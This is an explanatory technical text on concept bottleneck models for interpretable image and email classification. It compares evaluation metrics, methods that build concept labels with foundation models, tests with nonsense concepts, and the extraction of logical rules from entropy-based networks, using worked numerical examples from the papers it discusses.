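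- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on photographs with the concept and the accuracy on photographs without it. Always saying "no" scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The second decoder that Bogani and colleagues built shows that this problem arises in practice. It reads emails and scores six concepts that help to separate fraudulent messages from legitimate ones. One concept is whether the email urges the reader to open an attachment, which was true of 67 of the 1,000 test emails. For this concept, the decoder had a recall of 0.07 and a precision of 0.71, which correspond to five correct detections, two false alarms and 62 misses. Its accuracy was therefore 93.6%, hardly better than the 93.3% from always answering "no", and its balanced accuracy was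 about 54%.

Averages can hide such a failure. Pooling the answers for all six email concepts gives an F1 of 0.83, because the common concepts dominate the count. Computing F1 for each concept and averaging the results gives 0.63. The complete model also classified 92.3% of the emails correctly, even though it missed more than nine in ten of the requests to open an attachment. Anyone who reads the concept scores as an explanation therefore needs the figure for each concept.

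In Koh and colleagues' comparison on the bird dataset, the gap between linear probes and bottleneck models was wider when measured by F1 score than by accuracy. The probes had a concept accuracy of 90.7% and an F1 score of 0.77, while the bottleneck models had an accuracy of 96.6% and an F1 score of 0.92.

Even a genuine accuracy of 96.6% across 112 concepts means nearly four mistakes per photograph on average. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster. A decoder that confuses two species is likely to get wrong all the attributes on which they differ, while other photographs have no mistakes. Average accuracy can be the same whether mistakes are independent or clustered, so it helps to also report the share of photographs with every concept right.

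### What labels cost, and how far to trust them

Training with concept labels may require fewer images. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it. The smaller set still needed more labels. The full training set has 21,340 X-rays with one grade each, while a quarter of them, with ten concepts and a grade each, needs almost 59,000 labels. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra labelling can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive or expensive procedure, but a doctor already looking at an image can add a few findings with little extra effort. They found no comparable reduction in the number of images needed for the bird data.

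Noise in the labels reduces the benefit. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the concepts depend linearly on the input and the target depends linearly on the concepts, both with random noise. They compare the excess error of an independent bottleneck model, meaning its error beyond the unavoidable minimum, with that of a standard model. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two is at most

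((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of input values, k the number of concepts, σ_C² the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² that of the noise in the target. Take one concept for every hundred input values. If the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the target, the bottleneck model has at most 10% of the standard model's excess error. With equal noise the limit is about 50%, and with concepts ten times as noisy as the target it is 91%, which leaves almost no guaranteed advantage. Real decoders aren't linear, so the exact percentages don't carry over to them.

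Galliamov and colleagues tested an extreme form of bad labelling by replacing whole concepts in CUB with random ones. They then corrected the model's concept scores group by group and averaged the species accuracy over the whole process. For a jointly trained model with soft scores, the average fell from 54.4% with no random concepts to 53.1% with four, 46.1% with 32 and 32.1% with 64. Four random concepts did little harm, perhaps because the remaining concepts overlap with the ones they replaced. Ordinary labelling mistakes differ because they affect a few photographs under every concept and can favour one answer over another.

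Such mistakes are more common for some concepts than others. In Bogani and colleagues' study, two of the researchers separately labelled the items using the same written definitions. They agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails, whose concepts include an "operational tone". When labellers disagree this often, a decoder's accuracy partly measures how closely it matches one labeller's judgement. The email decoder was trained on labels produced by large language models, which the dataset's creators had prompted with experts' annotations of some of the emails.

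## Building a concept decoder without human concept labels

CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, has human labels for 40 concepts, such as "bangs" and "wearing necktie", or about eight million labels in total. Adding a 41st concept would take another 200,000 labels, and a model trained on the existing labels can't use a concept that was left off the original list. Most applications have no such labels. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used models trained on other data to supply the concept names, the scores or the training labels.

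### Where the names and scores come from

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods, which differ in what replaces the human labeller.

| Recipe | Source of the names | What produces the score | What training fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free (2023) | Language model | A layer that imitates CLIP's similarities | That layer, then f |
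| LaBo (2023) | Language model | CLIP's similarities themselves | Only f |
| Post-hoc (2023) | An existing labelled dataset, or chosen phrases | Position along a concept direction | The directions (unless they come from phrases), then f |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | Language model | A decoder trained on an object detector's labels | The decoder, then f |
| Discover-then-name (2024) | A phrase matched to each feature afterwards | A feature of a sparse autoencoder | The autoencoder, then f |

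To build Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free bottleneck, the designer gives a language model the class names and asks what would help to recognise each class. For a white-throated sparrow, it might return "a white throat" and "a striped crown". Filters then remove some unsuitable answers, but Debole and colleagues still found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the filtered lists that researchers had used for photographs of birds.

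CLIP then scores each phrase by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the image's. The label-free method computes this similarity for every training image and phrase, then trains a linear layer on an image network's features to reproduce it. LaBo ("language in a bottle") skips this layer and passes the similarities to the class predictor, so CLIP has to run on every new image.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. For the concept "striped", the designer takes pictures of striped and unstriped things from a labelled collection such as Broden and finds the flat boundary that best separates their feature vectors. The concept direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and a new image's score is its position along that direction. This still relies on human labels, but the designer can reuse labels that people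 made for other pictures. Another version uses CLIP's embedding of the word "striped" as the direction. Debole and colleagues point out that this version is equivalent to LaBo.

VLG-CBM (vision-language-guided concept bottleneck model) returns to yes-or-no labels. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase, draws a box around each match for a concept in a training image and gives each box a confidence score. The designer discards the low-confidence boxes, uses the rest as concept labels and trains the decoder with cross-entropy, as with human labels. Training can also include crops of the boxed regions, which makes it harder for the decoder to rely on the background.

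### Features first, names last

The discover-then-name recipe learns features first and names them afterward, the reverse of the usual order. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an image's embedding as a combination of features from a dictionary of thousands, with only a few active at a time. CLIP then supplies a name for each feature. Nobody chooses what the features stand for, so the designer can't ask for a particular concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a hybrid method that names the discovered concepts, labels each one as present or absent in a subset of the images, and trains a new concept layer on those labels.

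These dictionaries are often far larger than a task needs. In *AnyBottle* (2026), Stammer, Rao and colleagues build a smaller bottleneck by starting with an empty one and adding one feature at a time. They first train a "teacher", an ordinary opaque classifier on the same frozen network. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the features chosen so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual, R.
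2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that influenced the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. Make a shortlist of the features that are active in those patches.
4. Score each feature j on the shortlist by ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists its activations on all the images, and add the feature with the highest score. A high score means that the feature varies with what the bottleneck still gets wrong.

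On Imagenette, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. The final training stage teaches the class predictor to work with only the first few features in this order. The predictor needed two features to become more than 90% confident about a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% for one of a polar bear. The last step is to name the features. An automated agent can generate or edit images to test what each feature responds to, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

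On six image datasets, AnyBottle's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below the teacher's, and sometimes above it. It used fewer concepts than four earlier methods on every dataset except ISIC-7, a set of skin-lesion images, where it needed 135 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy. Stammer and colleagues also report that their features are more consistent, meaning that the images that most strongly activate a feature resemble one another. A consistent feature can still have the wrong name, and they leave checking the names to future work. They also warn that the bottleneck will copy any shortcut the teacher relies on, such as the background. The researchers used AI tools to write some of the experimental code and say they did not systematically test all of it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

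### A similarity is not a truth value

Logical rules need predicates that are true or false, but CLIP gives the cosine similarity between an image and a text, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. No fixed value in that range means that a concept is absent.

| Photograph | White throat? | Similarity to "white throat" | Striped breast? | Similarity to "striped breast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.26 | No | 0.28 |
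| B | Yes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.31 |
| C | No | 0.22 | No | 0.27 |
| D | No | 0.21 | Yes | 0.30 |

For both phrases, every bird with the property scores higher than every bird without it. But bird A, which has a white throat and a plain breast, scores higher for "striped breast" than for "white throat". A cut-off of 0.5 makes both predicates false for all four birds, and a cut-off of 0 makes both true for all four. A cut-off of 0.235 classifies the throats correctly but labels every breast as striped.

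Rescaling the similarity scores doesn't solve this. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average similarity over the training images and divides by the standard deviation, so a score of zero means average for those images. If nine in ten of the birds have white throats, a typical white-throated bird will score close to zero, and a cut-off at zero will reject many white-throated birds.

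Calibration turns the similarity s into a probability, for instance with p = σ(as + b), where σ is the logistic function. The designer fits a and b separately for each concept, using images labelled for that concept. Suppose this gives a = 100 for both concepts, with b = −23.5 for the throat and b = −29 for the breast. Bird A then gets σ(2.5) = 0.92 for "white throat" and σ(−1) = 0.27 for "striped breast", and 0.5 works as a cut-off for both. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 have the concept. Fitting a and b takes human labels, which the method was meant to avoid, but far fewer than training a whole decoder would, because each concept has only two numbers to fit.

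The calibration also has to be repeated for each vision-language model. Tapli and colleagues compared four models and found that SAIL's similarities were much more spread out than CLIP's, for both meaningful and meaningless phrases.

### Machine labels compared with human labels

Debole and colleagues tested how well machine-supplied concepts match human ones. (The journal *Machine Learning* published a later version of the paper in 2026.) They gave every system the concept list that the human labellers had used, so an unsuitable vocabulary couldn't explain a bad result. They used three datasets:

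- Shapes3d has computer-drawn scenes and 42 concepts for the colour, size and shape of things. The task is to detect a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA has 39 concepts once gender, the 40th, becomes the class.
- CUB has 112 concepts here.

The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On CUB, Grounding DINO's labels had an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90. The best labels for CelebA came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.67. On Shapes3d, CLIP's labels had a precision of only 0.32 and recall of 0.30. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes are too unlike the photographs these models were trained on, since words like "red" and "cube" must have appeared in the training data. CLIP's figures probably overstate its performance, because Debole and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each concept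 on its image embeddings to get yes-or-no answers.

LLaVA also had an advantage on CUB because its prompt named the bird's species before asking about the concept. It could have answered from general knowledge of the species without using the photograph. If the labels come from a majority vote within each species, as they usually do for this dataset, such answers would still count as correct.

The next table shows how the complete models performed. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class, then the accuracy of the concept scores (AUC), then the leakage score.

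| Model | Concept labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | People | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
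| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

Accurate classification is poor evidence that a model's concepts are right. On CelebA, all four models with machine labels predicted gender at least as well as the model with human labels, although their concepts were less accurate. On Shapes3d, the label-free model detected red pills almost perfectly even though its concept accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the standard bottleneck.

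AUC normally means the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The values above are hard to read that way. The table gives 0.31 for LaBo on Shapes3d, but *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72, and neither paper explains the difference. The two papers rank the models in nearly the same order, so the table is more useful for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

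To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They train one classifier on the predicted scores of the first few concepts and another on the true labels of the same concepts. If the predicted scores work better, they must contain information about the class that the true labels don't. They repeat this with longer and longer lists of concepts and average the advantage to get a score between 0 and 1. The LLaVA baseline's score of 0.99 on CelebA may come partly from its prompt, which stated the person's gender before asking about lipstick or neckties.

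A low leakage score doesn't mean the concepts are good. LaBo scored 0.01 on CUB, but it also identified the species poorly. The other models' results on CUB need some caution too, because they all started from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. A decoder built on such a network could identify the species first and infer the concepts from it.

### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

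The label-free model, LaBo and VLG-CBM scored lower on CUB here than in their original publications, which used longer, machine-written concept lists. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list conveys more information about the class, even if the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the relevant concepts for ImageNet100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, in another test, with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. A bottleneck with a linear decoder and a linear class predictor still classified more than 85% of images correctly.

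This can happen because the class predictor can undo the decoder. Suppose a network describes each image with two features, u and v, and two meaningless concepts have the scores s₁ = u + 2v and s₂ = 3u − v. Then u = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and v = (3s₁ − s₂)/7. Any weighted sum of u and v is also a weighted sum of s₁ and s₂, so the class predictor can match any linear classifier on the original features, whatever the concepts are called. Recovering every feature exactly takes at least as many independent scores as there are features. The ten findings used for knee X-rays are too few for that, but the machine-written list for ImageNet100 has 4,751 concepts.

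If the features are partly redundant, fewer scores than features can preserve all their information. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that m random scores are generally enough if the features vary in only m independent directions. They also used random directions as concepts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts did only slightly better.

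Tapli and colleagues fix this by putting a non-linear step inside the decoder, which stops the two linear parts from collapsing into one. Nonsense concepts then reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. They conclude that predictions now genuinely pass through the concepts, which seems too strong. Accuracy was about 85% with relevant concepts, so it was still about 60% with nonsense ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

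Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept similarities into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.660 for the relevant concepts and 4.504 for the Roman law terms. With CLIP, the values were nearly identical (4.479 and 4.480). On CUB, CLIP gave lower entropy for the Roman law terms (4.422) than for the human-annotated bird attributes (4.456). They describe the separation as consistent across models, but the CLIP results contradict this.

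### Errors that the class predictor hides

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to detect bad concepts even when the predicted classes are correct. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shapes, colours and textures, and combined each decoder with two class predictors. One was trained on the decoder's scores, as usual. The other, called the oracle, applied the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts. If the score called "red" measures stripes, the trained predictor can adapt, but the oracle can't.

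| What the decoder learned from | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP similarities | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 similarities | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
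| Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, while the oracle's accuracy ranged from 1.00 down to 0.04, barely above chance for 36 classes. Grounding DINO still had fairly high concept accuracy because it seldom found these shapes, and a detector that rarely answers "yes" is usually right when most concepts are absent. Some of the oracle's failures may also come from poor calibration, since a fixed rule can't adjust to scores on the wrong scale.

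The low scores have two causes. In the third row, the labels were correct but the training images looked nothing like the task's images. The decoder was 98% accurate on images like those it was trained on, but 77% accurate on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how to detect this risk without any concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it can do so easily, the concepts probably won't transfer. Across pairs of their four datasets, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of accuracy, though all four were variants made for the same synthetic task.

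In the last three rows, the images were right but the labels or similarities were wrong. Random mistakes do little harm, as the second row shows. For common losses, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a decoder trained on machine labels is as good as one trained on true labels if the average of (machine label − true label) × feature is zero for every feature of the network. A model that assigns the label "boat" whenever a picture shows water violates this condition because its mistakes coincide with the features for water, and the decoder then learns to detect water.

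Random flips don't meet the condition exactly either. If a quarter of the labels flip, a concept that is present is labeled 1 only 75% of the time, so a well-fitted decoder would score it 0.75 instead of 1. Rounding at 0.5 still gives the right answer, but the score is no longer an accurate probability.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking imperfect labelling models by the correlation between their errors and the network's features. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer it under this criterion. But it also had by far the worst result with the oracle. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide, and the size of the errors also matters.

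### What 340 labelled images can repair

A small number of human labels can fix much of this. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues label 340 training images and use a Gaussian process to extend those labels to other images. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point mainly from nearby labelled points, and its predictions are less certain when there are none nearby. Here the points are image embeddings from CLIP or DINOv3, a network trained on images alone. The method starts with 40 labelled images and adds 60 at a time, using the Gaussian process's uncertainty to choose which concepts need labels.

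The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. Derma is a set of skin-lesion images whose "concepts" are seven lesion types. "From scratch" refers to an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images.

| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best model with machine labels only | 340 images, from scratch | 340 images, Gaussian process on CLIP | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
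| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The Gaussian process's scores were also much better calibrated, with errors of 0.02 to 0.04 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for LaBo's raw similarities. Even bottlenecks trained with human labels for every image had errors of 0.32 to 0.41, so accurate labels don't guarantee calibrated scores. The bottlenecks' errors may come from giving rare concepts extra weight during training, which pushes scores upwards.

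These results suggest that the image embeddings already contained much of the information about the concepts, and that matching the embeddings to phrases was the weak step. The Gaussian process may matter less for accuracy, because a linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did about as well on CelebA and Derma with DINOv3 embeddings.

The gain on CUB is the hardest to interpret. The 340 labelled images average 1.7 per species, and birds of one species usually share labels. A method that finds the most similar labelled bird and copies its concepts would therefore score well without detecting features such as a striped breast. The labelling is also still substantial work, since 340 photographs with 112 concepts each could need up to 38,000 labels, compared with about 540,000 for the whole training set.

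## Extracting logical rules from the concept space

If the class predictor f is a neural network with hidden layers, a person can't see which concepts it uses for a given species or how it combines them, even if all 108 inputs are named. In 2021, Barbiero and colleagues designed an entropy-based network in which training pushes each class to depend on only a few concepts. Software can then record the network's output for each combination of those concepts and turn these outputs into a logical rule.

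### Choosing a few concepts

The entropy-based network has a separate first layer for each class, because the concepts that identify a sparrow differ from those that identify an albatross. In each of these layers, a concept's relevance γ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting it to the layer's neurons. A concept whose weights are all close to zero has almost no influence on the prediction for that class.

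The softmax function turns the relevances into shares that add up to 1:

α_j = e^(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l e^(γ_l/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a positive number that the designer sets. Dividing each share by the largest gives the rescaled shares, and a concept can appear in the rule only if its rescaled share is at least 0.5. The table shows this calculation for three concepts with invented relevances and τ = 1.

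| Concept | Relevance | Share | Rescaled share | Can appear in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 3.0 | 0.549 | 1 | Yes |
| c2 | 2.7 | 0.406 | 0.741 | Yes |
| c3 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.082 | No |

The rescaled share equals e^(−(γ_max − γ_j)/τ), so a concept stays if its relevance is within τ ln 2 (about 0.69τ) of the highest. At τ = 1, c2 stays because it is 0.3 below the highest, and c3 is dropped because it is 2.5 below. At τ = 0.4, only c1 would stay. At τ = 5, the value Barbiero and colleagues used for the handwritten digits, all three would stay.

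The layer also multiplies each score by its rescaled share before applying the weights, so a photograph's scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.9, 0.22 and 0.07. The third concept's value is small but not zero, so it can change a close decision even though it will not appear in any rule.

To push the shares apart, training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. The penalty is λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ α_j ln α_j, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. In the example it is 0.835, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.099. A larger λ concentrates the shares on fewer concepts but may reduce accuracy.

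A more common way to make a network use few inputs is to penalise the absolute size of its weights directly. Barbiero and colleagues compared this with the entropy penalty on a small artificial task with four true-or-false inputs, in which one class depended only on whether exactly one of the first two was true. With the weight penalty, the irrelevant third input kept a rescaled share of about 0.99, while the entropy penalty pushed the shares of irrelevant inputs close to zero.

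### From a truth table to a rule

After training, the software runs a set of examples through the network and rounds the concept scores and the network's output to true or false at 0.5. The scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 for c1, c2 and c3 become true, false and true. Since c3 was not selected, only (true, false) remains. If the network's output for the class is at least 0.5, this example yields the rule "c1 AND NOT c2".

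Stacking the results for many examples gives an observed truth table. Suppose that c1 is "white throat", c2 is "striped breast" and 100 photographs give these invented counts:

| White throat | Striped breast | Network's answer for the class | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Yes | 57 |
| True | True | Yes | 3 |
| False | True | No | 31 |
| False | False | No | 9 |

Each row with a "yes" becomes an AND of its concept values, and joining these with OR gives "(white throat AND NOT striped breast) OR (white throat AND striped breast)". Whether the breast is striped makes no difference, so the rule simplifies to "white throat". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which electrical engineers have long used to simplify circuits, finds such reductions automatically.

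In practice, the method ranks the positive rows by how many examples support them and adds them one at a time, only as long as the rule's accuracy on a validation set improves. The network may have misclassified the three photographs of birds with a white throat and a striped breast, in which case leaving out their row makes the rule more accurate. But it also makes the rule a less faithful description of the network, which did answer "yes" for those birds.

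The table is also incomplete when many concepts remain, because most of their combinations may never occur in the data. The finished rule returns "no" for every combination missing from the data, regardless of what the network would predict.

Filling in such a table doesn't require a specially built class predictor. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) proposes a pretrained model that takes labeled true-or-false examples and returns a rule in disjunctive normal form, without retraining for each new set of variables. A designer could give it rounded concept scores. The resulting rule would describe those examples, but not necessarily a classifier already trained on them.

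### What the rule says about a photograph

To apply the rule to a raw input x, the software computes g(x), rounds the scores, keeps the selected concepts and checks the formula on the result. Because the rule uses only the output of g, it describes f but does not explain g.

Rounding can also make the explanations differ from f's behavior, because f uses the unrounded scores. Barbiero and colleagues describe two inputs with scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). Both round to (false, true), so they share a row and an explanation, although f can treat them differently. Where this causes problems, the researchers suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, such as "slightly striped" and "heavily striped", but this requires new labels and lengthens the list of concepts.

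Scores just below the cut-off cause more trouble. Suppose g scores a badly written digit 0.48 for "three", 0.46 for "eight" and close to 0 for everything else. Every predicate is then false, which matches none of the ten rows for a single digit, so neither the rule for "odd" nor the rule for "even" applies. But f still receives these scores and returns an answer. If the score for "three" rose to 0.51, the rule for "odd" would apply in full, without showing how close the decision was.

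Predicting from rounded scores can reduce accuracy. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary bottleneck models with versions that use hard, true-or-false concepts. Accuracy fell from 75.20% to 63.57% on the CUB birds and from 55.39% to 47.40% on CIFAR-100 with hard concepts. The entropy-based network avoids this loss by predicting from the unrounded scores, but its rules then only approximate its predictions.

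The cut-off of 0.5 is also a choice. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) extracted true-or-false rules from one trained network at many cut-offs. The rules' accuracy levelled off between 0.2 and 0.55, but their agreement with the network's ranking tended to rise with the cut-off. Above 0.8, the rule gave the same answer every time. The cut-off that produces the most accurate rules may therefore not produce the rules that best describe the model.

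### How errors build up in a conjunction

A rule that joins several concepts with AND depends on all of them. If each of four concepts is predicted correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are correct 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. With ten concepts, this falls to about 60%.

Most of these errors make the rule miss birds it should cover. When a bird meets all four conditions, a single wrong predicate makes the AND false, so the rule misses 19% of such birds. A bird that fails exactly one condition triggers the rule only if g gets that condition wrong and the other three right, which happens about 4% of the time. For a bird that fails two conditions, the chance is about 0.2%.

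Because a decoder's errors tend to cluster, a long rule usually loses less accuracy than multiplying the per-concept accuracies suggests. Joining alternatives with OR also helps, since a bird missed by one AND clause may match another. Still, a short rule gives the decoder fewer concepts to get wrong, which is a reason besides readability to use few concepts.

### The experiments of 2021

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on the intensive-care, political, digit and bird data described earlier. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and training five times, each time testing on a different part. The opaque reference model for digits and birds was an image network that predicted the class directly from the photograph. For the two tables of named measurements, it was a standard neural network.

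| Dataset | Network accuracy | Opaque model | Rule F1 | Fidelity | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05% | 77.81% | 66.93% | 79.11% | 3.50 | 28.75% |
| V-Dem | 94.51% | 94.53% | 89.88% | 90.90% | 3.10 | 46.25% |
| MNIST even/odd | 99.81% | 99.72% | 99.62% | 99.63% | 50.00 | 100.00% |
| CUB | 92.95% | 93.10% | 95.24% | 99.86% | 3.74 | 35.52% |

F1 measures how well the rules identify the true classes, averaged over classes. Fidelity is how often a rule's prediction matches the network's, and complexity is the number of terms in a rule. Consistency is how often the same concepts reappear when the network is trained on a different part of the data.

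The network's accuracy was close to the opaque model's on all four datasets, so pushing it to use few concepts did little harm. The quality of the rules varied more between datasets. On the intensive-care data, they disagreed with the network for about one patient in five, so a doctor relying on a rule would often be wrong about what the network predicted.

The fidelity of 99.86% on birds is less impressive than it looks if one counts the answers species by species. Only about one bird in 200 belongs to a given species, so a rule that always answered "no" would agree with an accurate network about 99.5% of the time. The F1 score of 95.24% is better evidence, because such a rule couldn't reach it. But it doesn't show that the rules beat the network's 92.95%, because checking one species at a time is a different task from choosing among 200.

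The researchers compared their rules with those from three other methods:

- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it can be read as a rule.
- A Bayesian rule list first collects patterns that occur often in the data, then uses statistics to choose an ordered list of if-then rules from them.
- A ψ network (psi network) is an earlier neural network, also built for rule extraction, that removes most of its own connections during training.

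Each cell gives the rules' F1 score, then their complexity.

| Dataset | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 66.93% / 3.50 | 69.15% / 66.60 | 70.59% / 57.70 | 49.51% / 20.60 |
| V-Dem | 89.88% / 3.10 | 85.45% / 30.20 | 91.21% / 145.70 | 67.08% / 9.68 error, 5.40 |
| MNIST even/odd | 99.62% / 50.00 | 99.74% / 47.50 | 99.79% / 1,352.30 | 65.64% / 96.90 |
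| CUB | 95.24% / 3.74 | 89.36% / 45.92 | 96.02% / 8.87 | 76.10% / 15.96 |

The table includes the standard error of the ψ network's F1 score on V-Dem because, at 9.68 percentage points, it is by far the largest. Bayesian rule lists had the most accurate rules on every dataset, usually by a small margin, but their rules were always longer than the entropy-based network's. The entropy-based network had the shortest rules except on MNIST, where the decision tree's were slightly shorter. Extracting rule lists for the bird dataset took about three days, compared with under three minutes for the entropy-based network. The comparison somewhat favours the entropy-based network, since Barbiero and colleagues tuned its settings for both model and rule accuracy but ran the rule lists with default settings.

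### Reading the extracted rules

The complexity of 50 on the digit task comes from five digits times ten literals, where a literal is a predicate or its negation. The rule for "even" begins "zero AND NOT one AND NOT two" and continues through all ten digits, then does the same for two, four, six and eight. The entropy penalty was very weak (λ = 10⁻⁷) and the temperature was high, so every concept stayed in the rule.

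Simplification doesn't shorten this rule, because it treats combinations that never occurred as false. If it could give them either value, "zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight" and "NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine" would both fit the data equally well, with five literals each. But for the badly written digit that makes every predicate false, the first rule gives "not even" and the second gives "even", and the ordinary digits in the data can't show which is right.

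Barbiero and colleagues also write the correct answer for "odd" more compactly, as "one XOR three XOR five XOR seven XOR nine". XOR, the exclusive OR, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so a chain of XORs is true whenever an odd number of inputs are true. The chain therefore means "one of these digits" only if exactly one digit concept is true. If g marks both "three" and "five" as true, the chain is false even though both digits are odd.

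The rules for the birds are short. The rule for the rhinoceros auklet requires only a length of 9 to 16 inches and buff legs. This may separate the species from the other 199 in the dataset, but many other birds in the wild would also fit, so the extracted rules distinguish classes within one dataset but don't define them.

The low consistency on CUB, 35.52%, probably has a similar cause. Many short combinations of attributes can single out one species in a table of 200, and a different training split leads the network to a different combination. The auklet's rule is therefore not evidence that its bill doesn't matter, since another run might produce a rule that uses the bill and ignores the legs.

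Rules for opposite classes can also contradict each other, because each class has its own first layer and its own selection of concepts. For the intensive-care data, one pair of extracted rules was:

- Recovers: no liver disease AND no stroke AND no malignancy.
- Doesn't recover: malignancy OR (high age AND first-day intravenous fluids outside the normal range).

An elderly patient with an abnormal fluid intake and none of the three conditions satisfies both rules, while a younger patient with a stroke and no malignancy satisfies neither. The network must still assign each patient one class, and the rules don't show how it does so.

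### Rules that make the prediction

These gaps arise because the rule only approximates the network that makes the decision. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which instead generates a new rule for each input and evaluates that rule to compute the class.

The model represents each concept by a score and an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more detail than the score. Two small networks take each embedding as input. One determines whether the concept would appear in the rule as it is or with a NOT, and the other determines whether the concept is relevant. The rule joins the relevant concepts with AND, and the model evaluates it using only the scores.

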